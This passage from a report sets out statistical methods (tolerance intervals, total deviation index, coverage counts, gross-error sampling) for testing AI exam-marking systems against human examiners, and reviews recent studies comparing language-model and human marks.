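A tolerance interval treats the two limits as a pair, whereas separate confidence intervals treat each limit on its own. The tolerance interval is the range bias ± k × spread, with k chosen so that the range contains at least 95% of all differences with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence, Chatfield and colleagues give k as 2.76 for 20 pairs, 2.38 for 50 and 2.23 for 100. The department accepts the machine if the whole range lies inside the band. In the 10-mark example, the range for 100 scripts extends just over 1 mark either side of zero, so the machine still fails, but by much less than with the exact intervals.

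Carkeet prefers the paired approach for most purposes, because people usually want to know the range between the limits. Statisticians disagree about the confidence level. Chatfield and colleagues list recommendations to use 95%, to use 80% or 90%, and to report 2.5% and 97.5% together. A department should choose the level when it chooses the band, because a lower level makes the test easier to pass.

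The total deviation index gives the result as a single number. Escaramís, Ascaso and Carrasco (2010), in *The Total Deviation Index estimated by Tolerance Intervals*, define it as the distance from zero that contains a chosen share of the differences, such as 95%. A simple approximation is:

total deviation index ≈ 1.96 × √(bias² + spread²)

According to *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, the index is useful when a band is hard to specify, though someone must still decide whether the result is small enough. The index also needs an upper confidence bound, which Escaramís and colleagues calculate from a tolerance interval.

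For the ten scripts, the index is about 2.6 marks, while the lower limit of agreement is −2.97. The index is smaller in size because it allows all 5% of the differences outside it to fall on one side, whereas the limits leave 2.5% on each side. Here, nearly all of that 5% comes from the machine marking too harshly. A band of 2.8 marks would contain the index but not the lower limit, so a department that wants to protect candidates from harsh marking should use the limits.

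The most direct method is to estimate the share of differences inside the band, which statisticians call the coverage probability. Escaramís and colleagues estimate it from a normal curve, but a department can also count the scripts inside the band. In the 10-mark example, about 97.4% of differences should be within 1 mark. If 195 of 200 scripts are, the share is 97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 94.3% to 99.2%, so the true share could still be below 95%. With 487 of 500 inside, the machine passes because the interval starts at 95.6%.

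Counting needs more scripts because it treats a difference of 0.9 marks the same as a difference of 0.1. But it does not assume a normal distribution, so it is better for short questions with whole-number marks and for exams where many candidates score near the maximum.

### Gross errors that the trial did not find

A department also has to count gross errors. If the true rate of gross errors is r, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen scripts is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time. A department that finds no gross errors in 100 scripts can say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. In an exam with 100,000 candidates, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 badly wrong marks.

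If a reasonably large sample of n scripts contains no gross errors, the upper bound on the rate of gross errors is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 scripts without a gross error, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The faulty machine described earlier, which has a 1% rate of gross errors, would make none in 37% of 100-script trials.

Few departments can afford to have people re-mark 3,000 scripts, but they may not need to. The software can mark old scripts that already have a human mark, and an examiner can look only at those where the two marks differ by more than the gross-error threshold. The New Zealand review found its six damaged essays this way among more than 37,000, and a trial of 100 would almost certainly have missed them.

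### Choosing the scripts

The calculations assume a random sample of the candidates who will take the exam, and n is the number of candidates, not answers. Compression does most harm to very weak and very strong scripts, but a random sample of 100 may contain only two or three of these. The department can add scripts from both ends of the mark range, but should analyse them separately or give them less weight in the overall figures. Otherwise the limits will describe a group with a larger share of extreme candidates than the real one. If the department chooses the extra scripts by their human marks, it should compare the machine's marks with a second, independent set of human marks to avoid the selection artefact in the bioscience study.

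One pair of limits can also hide differences in agreement between kinds of work or groups of candidates. *Tree models for covariate-dependent method agreement with repeated measurements in clinical research* (2026) questions the usual assumption that two methods agree equally well for everyone, and uses decision trees to look for patient characteristics that affect agreement. A department can start by comparing agreement across divisions it already knows about, such as calculations and essays, typed and handwritten scripts, or first-language and second-language writers.

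These checks need their own scripts. If a group makes up a tenth of a 200-script trial, its limits are estimated from only 20 scripts, and the margin is 0.81 of the spread, compared with 0.24 for all 200. The group's bias is easier to estimate than its limits. In the earlier example, the machine marked a group 4 marks too low, with a spread of 4.8. Twenty scripts from that group would typically give a confidence interval for the bias from about −6.2 to −1.8, which is entirely below zero. Requiring every group to pass the full acceptance test is much more demanding. If a good machine has an 80% chance of passing in each of five groups, it has only a 33% chance of passing in all five.

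A department that corrects the machine's bias needs fresh scripts to test the correction. Adding 0.7 to every automated mark in the ten-script example makes the bias exactly zero on those ten scripts, but not necessarily on others. The confidence interval for the original bias runs from −1.5 to 0.1, so the corrected machine could still be about 0.8 marks too harsh or too generous on average. Choosing the best of several prompts creates a similar problem, since the chosen prompt may have done well partly because it happened to suit the scripts used to compare them. The OpRaise researchers avoided this by testing their chosen prompts on separate assignments.

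A new version of the model counts as a new marker. The department can have both versions mark the same old scripts and calculate the limits of agreement between their marks, which needs no human marking. Large differences mean the earlier trial no longer applies. Small differences are reassuring only for the kinds of script in that trial, so the department should still compare the new version with examiners on a fresh sample before relying on it in a high-stakes exam.

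## What studies of language-model marking have found

Few published trials report the figures an acceptance test needs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies of essay marking from January 2022 to August 2025. They took a quadratic weighted kappa from 38 studies and a correlation from 22, while the other five used different indices. The kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. None of these figures shows how many marks a candidate might gain or lose.

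Several papers from 2026 report the bias and the average size of the differences, ignoring sign. When a paper gives those two figures but no limits, it is still possible to work out a minimum for the spread, because the root mean square of a set of differences is never smaller than their average size:

spread ≥ √(average size² − bias²)

This minimum is often large enough to show that a machine fails a ten per cent band.

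### The studies side by side

Two of the papers give numerical limits of agreement. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Rayed AlGhamdi compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6 with AlGhamdi's own on 20 handwritten computer graphics exams, each marked out of 20. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) compared marks from OpenAI's o4-mini-high with those of two instructors on 930 written answers, each marked out of 15, from three university courses.

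The other papers give less:

- Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared three inexpensive models with an instructor's marks on 3,041 answers from 79 computing students in Spain, each out of 10.
- In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 answers from an exam with a total of 10 marks.
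- Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, used 1,545 essays from a national trial exam in Estonia, each out of 27 and marked by two assessors.
- Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used the computer vision exams of 570 students, each out of 35 and marked by two graders.
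- *Comparing English Essay Scoring* (2026), a conference paper, compared ChatGPT-4o and Gemma3-12B with human raters on 1,244 essays by learners of English.

All figures in the table are percentages of the mark scale, and a positive bias means the machine gave higher marks than the humans on average. The Linux biases come from the average final grades. A blank cell means the paper does not report the figure or give enough information to answer the question.

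| Study | System | Bias | Limits of agreement | Inside ten per cent? | Human–human limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.4 | −3.3 to 10.05 | Just outside | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | o4-mini-high | −0.7 | −28.3 to 27.0 | No | −26.2 to 17.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −5.5 | | No | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen-flash | +12.8 | | No | Not measured |
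| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.6 | | No | Not measured |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | −0.2 | | No, for single answers | Not as limits |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | GPT 5.2 | −0.1 | | No, for single answers | Not as limits |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.6 | | No, for single answers | Not as limits |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | GLM 5 | −4.1 | | No, for single answers | Not as limits |
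| Karjus and colleagues, year 9 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | | No | Not as limits |
| Karjus and colleagues, year 9 | o4-mini | 0.0 | | No | Not as limits |
| Karjus and colleagues, year 9 | GPT-4.1 | +6.3 | | No | Not as limits |
| Karjus and colleagues, year 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −4.1 | | No | Not as limits |
| Karjus and colleagues, year 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −13.6 | | No | Not as limits |
| Karjus and colleagues, year 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +6.4 | | No | Not as limits |
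| Karjus and colleagues, year 12 | GPT-4.1 | +17.3 | | No | Not as limits |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | | | | Not as limits |
| Habibullah and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | −12.7 | | No | Not as limits |
| *Comparing English Essay Scoring* | ChatGPT-4o | | | | |

The biases for the Linux questions are uncertain. Gemini's bias of −0.014 marks per answer would add up to about −0.2 marks over the 16 questions, or 2% of the scale, but its average final grade was only 0.02 below the instructors'. The learner-essay summary reports a correlation of 0.58 for ChatGPT-4o and systematic discrepancies at the extremes of the scale. It does not give their direction, so ChatGPT-4o could have either compressed the range of marks or widened it.

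### Claude Opus 4.6 on twenty handwritten exams

Among the results with published limits, Claude's marks on the graphics exam came closest to fitting within a ten per cent band. AlGhamdi subtracted the AI marks from the human ones. With the signs reversed, so that a positive difference means Claude marked higher, the bias is +0.68 marks, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.68 and the limits are −0.66 and 2.01. The correlation is 0.97. AlGhamdi's discussion misreads the limits to mean that Claude's mark could be about two marks below the human one, when it could be about two marks above.

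The upper limit of agreement, 2.01 marks, is just outside a 2-mark band. With 20 papers, its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.6, or from 1.6 to 2.7 with the exact factors, so this sample is too small to show whether the true limit is above or below 2. The exam was also fairly easy to agree on, because a quarter of the marks were for multiple-choice questions, and Claude and AlGhamdi agreed on 99 of those 100 answers. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the other 15 marks, and the upper limit is 13% of those.

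AlGhamdi did all the human marking, so the study has no human–human limits, and there is no way to tell whether Claude was generous or AlGhamdi severe. AlGhamdi finished marking before seeing any of Claude's grades, so the two sets were independent at that stage. But AlGhamdi then compared them, re-examined some of the disagreements, and revised seven of Claude's grades and eleven of the human ones before calculating the results. Sixteen of these eighteen revisions made the two grades identical.

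Correcting a clear human mistake can improve the reference mark, although the person correcting it should not know the machine's mark. Correcting the machine's mistakes is harder to justify because it makes Claude look more accurate than it would be alone. The results then apply to Claude with a lecturer checking its work, which is how AlGhamdi used it.

Before the revisions, the bias was +1.13 marks. AlGhamdi does not report the original spread, but the revision log allows a rough estimate. The revisions lowered the difference by 1 to 2 marks on seven papers and left it unchanged on the other 13. If these reductions were unrelated to the remaining differences, the original spread was about 0.95 marks and the limits were about −0.7 and 3.0.

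A separate set of 15 papers, on which AlGhamdi revised nothing, is more informative. Claude's bias on these was +1.18 marks, its marks had a standard deviation of 3.68, and their correlation with AlGhamdi's was 0.95. Whatever the standard deviation of the human marks, the spread of the differences cannot be less than:

3.68 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 1.15

The upper limit is therefore at least 3.4 marks. Even with only 15 papers, the lower end of its confidence interval is above 2, so Claude does not meet a 2-mark tolerance on this set if the differences are roughly normal. When Claude marked the same papers again a week later, its bias was +1.37, and one paper's total changed by 2 marks between the runs.

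### o4-mini against two instructors

Kim and colleagues found that o4-mini's marks were on average only 0.10 below the mean of the two instructors' marks, but the limits of agreement were very wide, at −4.25 and 4.05 on a 15-mark scale. These limits are far outside the band of 1.5 marks that Kim and colleagues used as an illustration. The limits between the two instructors, −3.93 and 2.63, were also outside it.

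The small overall bias also hides larger biases in opposite directions on individual courses. The model's marks averaged 0.44 marks higher than the human marks on a prompt engineering course, but 0.50 lower on a Photoshop course and 0.59 lower on a video production course. On all three, the model marked only written answers and did not see the students' images or videos.

Kim and colleagues also compared the model with each instructor separately, which is necessary for a fair comparison with human disagreement. The differences between the model's marks and each instructor's had spreads of 2.3 and 2.2 marks, compared with 1.7 between the instructors. The earlier error algebra gives an error of about 1.2 marks for each instructor and about 1.9 for the model, so the model was less consistent than one instructor.

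Unlike most of the models described so far, o4-mini spread its marks more widely than the instructors did, tending to give weak answers lower marks and strong answers higher ones. The published agreement figures imply that its totals had a standard deviation of about 3.4 marks, compared with 2.7 for the instructors' average. The model's larger random errors explain only part of this gap.

Kim and colleagues tried to correct the model's marks by fitting a line for each course to predict the instructors' average mark from the model's. They fitted the lines on 70% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The limits narrowed from −4.29 and 4.19 to −3.16 and 3.33, about as far apart as the limits between the two instructors. Correcting only the average bias barely helped. The comparison with the instructors' limits favours the model, because its marks were measured against an average. Against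 a single instructor, its corrected limits would extend about 3.6 marks either side of the bias.

On 74 of the 930 answers, the model's total did not equal the sum of its marks for the five criteria. A department can avoid these errors by having ordinary software add the marks.

### Models differ more in bias than in spread

If the differences are roughly normal, a paper's bias and average error determine the spread. The average size of the differences, ignoring sign, is:

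spread × √(2/π) × e^(−bias²/(2 × spread²)) + |bias| × [1 − 2Φ(−|bias|/spread)]

Solving this for the three models that Zhao and colleagues compared gives spreads between 1.5 and 1.65 marks out of 10. The models' biases differed much more, at −0.55 for DeepSeek, +1.28 for Qwen and +0.06 for Gemini. Qwen had the largest average error, 1.61 marks, but the smallest estimated spread, so subtracting 1.28 from each of its marks would make it about as accurate as Gemini.

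The Estonian essays show the same pattern. On the year 9 essays, the five models' biases ranged from −3.66 to +1.71 marks out of 27, while their estimated spreads were all between 3.2 and 3.6. GPT-4.1's bias on the year 12 essays was +4.68 marks, more than a sixth of the scale, although Karjus and colleagues describe all the biases as relatively small. Prompting GPT-4.1 not to be lenient reduced its bias only to +4.27.

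A bias measured on one exam may not apply to another. GPT-4.1 was nearly three times as generous to year 12 as to year 9, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 1.11 marks harsh to 1.73 marks generous. Claude Opus 4.6 was generous on the graphics exam but harsh on the Linux exam and at all three universities in the analysis by Corsi and colleagues. In that analysis, the spread also depended more on the university than on the model.

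### Types of question and mark schemes

On the graphics exam, Claude's average error was largest on questions that asked students to judge between competing arguments, at 21% of the available marks, compared with 16% on short written answers and 11% on a drawing question. Claude was least consistent when it re-marked the drawing question, giving only 5 of 15 drawings the same mark twice. AlGhamdi also found that Claude sometimes gave credit for the right vocabulary without an explanation, and once gave a mark for an answer the student had crossed out.

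Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues concluded that agreement falls as Linux commands become more complex, but it barely fell for Gemini, their best system. With the full rubric, Gemini's intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.894 on the simplest questions and 0.883 on the most advanced. The rubric had a clearer effect, reducing the four models' average errors by 25% to 31% and bringing every bias closer to zero. Each model's average error fell by more than the difference in average error between the best and worst models with the rubric.

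That rubric helped more than the full mark schemes did with the psychology essays described earlier, perhaps because it was so detailed. The models still sometimes penalised students for using a filename they had correctly created in a previous question, because each answer was marked in isolation.

Small changes to a prompt can also change the marks a lot. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling the models to be harsh, to give the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for work that did not run correctly. On the computer vision exam, 14 of 17 open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run) then had average errors of 8 marks or more. That is at least three times the average difference between two human graders. Three of them gave almost every student zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to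 5.17, but both still distinguished between students.

The same instruction made seven of the 17 open-weights models more accurate on a second exam, in machine learning. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so the harsh prompt partly cancelled their bias. On the computer vision exam, removing the official solution moved a cheaper Gemini model from 1.78 marks too harsh to 3.30 marks too generous.

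Models given separate criteria may not judge them independently. The models that marked the Spanish computing answers gave separate marks for coverage, reasoning and terminology, and Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between these marks. A model that overestimates an answer on one criterion will therefore probably overestimate it on the others, and adding the marks together will cancel little of the error.

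Language models may not be the best tool for every criterion. On punctuation, spelling and formatting in the Estonian essays, Karjus and colleagues got smaller errors than the language models' by using statistical models based on the number of corrections made by spelling and grammar software. The statistical models had some advantage because they could predict fractions of a mark, while the language models gave whole marks.

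### Other differences between the studies

Percentages of the mark scale make the studies look more comparable than they are, because Zhao and colleagues compared marks for single answers and AlGhamdi compared totals for whole exams. If Gemini's errors were independent, its spread of about 15% of the scale on a single answer would shrink to about 5% over ten answers, which is close to Claude's 3.4% on the graphics exam. The errors may not be independent, though, since the 79 students wrote an average of almost 40 answers each.

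Agreement between human markers varies just as much. On the computer vision exam, two graders differed by 2.61 marks on average, but the average for each of the ten fixed pairs ranged from 0.85 to 3.55. In Estonia's real year 12 exam, a third assessor marks an essay when the first two differ by more than 30%, which happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. If the 30% refers to the mark scale and the differences are roughly normal, the human limits of agreement were about 31% of the scale either side of zero in 2023 and 34% in 2024.

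Karjus and colleagues added up the lower of the two assessors' marks on each criterion, did the same with the higher marks, and checked whether the machine's total fell between the two sums. This is a generous version of the human benchmark, because the range is wider than the gap between the assessors' own totals whenever each assessor is harsher on some criteria. The best model's total still fell within the range on only 68% of year 9 essays.

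### Newer models

Comparing an old study with a new one can't show whether models have improved. ChatGPT 4o's limits of agreement in Jade and Yartsev's trial covered more than three-quarters of the mark scale, while Claude's on the graphics exam covered 13%. But the two studies used different questions, mark schemes and examiners. To separate the effect of the model from that of the exam, researchers need to have older and newer models mark the same scripts.

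Newer models have not consistently agreed better with human markers than older ones. On the Estonian year 9 essays, Gemini 2.0 Flash had much less bias than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but almost the same estimated spread. GPT-4.1 was more biased than the older GPT-4o, with a similar spread. On the bioscience essays described earlier, GPT-5.1 was no closer to the human average than GPT-4o was.

The computer vision exam gives the best evidence of progress. GPT-5.5 had an average error of 2.43 marks, against 4.69 for GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement was in bias, since GPT-5.4 was on average 4.45 marks too harsh. The estimated spread fell from about 3.2 marks to at most about 3.0. When Habibullah and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to be lenient, its average error fell to 2.69, close to GPT-5.5's.

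Gemini 3 Flash appears to have had a smaller spread as well. It had almost no bias and an average error of 1.64 marks, compared with 4.10 for an older Gemini Pro. If its differences were normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 2.1 marks and the limits of agreement were about 4.0 marks either side of zero, or 11.5% of the scale. These limits are slightly too wide for a ten per cent band, but much narrower than the 18% that the same calculation gives for two human graders.

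Part of this advantage comes from comparing the machine with the average of two graders. A third grader as accurate as those two would have differed from their average by about 2.26 marks, not 2.61. Gemini 3 Flash's average difference is well below 2.26, but GPT-5.5's is not. Habibullah and colleagues used a paired test to allow for the averaging, and also found Gemini 3 Flash better than a human grader and GPT-5.5 about equal to one. Claude Opus 5, another recent model, was significantly worse than a human grader on this exam, although on the machine learning exam its average error was below the average difference between graders.

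None of these studies tested the newest models available in December 2026, but a department may gain more from training a model on its own marked scripts than from waiting for a new release. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weights models on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams. All five had been significantly worse than a human grader, but after training they matched or beat one on both exams. The harsh instructions that had made some of the models almost useless before training now changed their average errors by no more than 0.32 marks.
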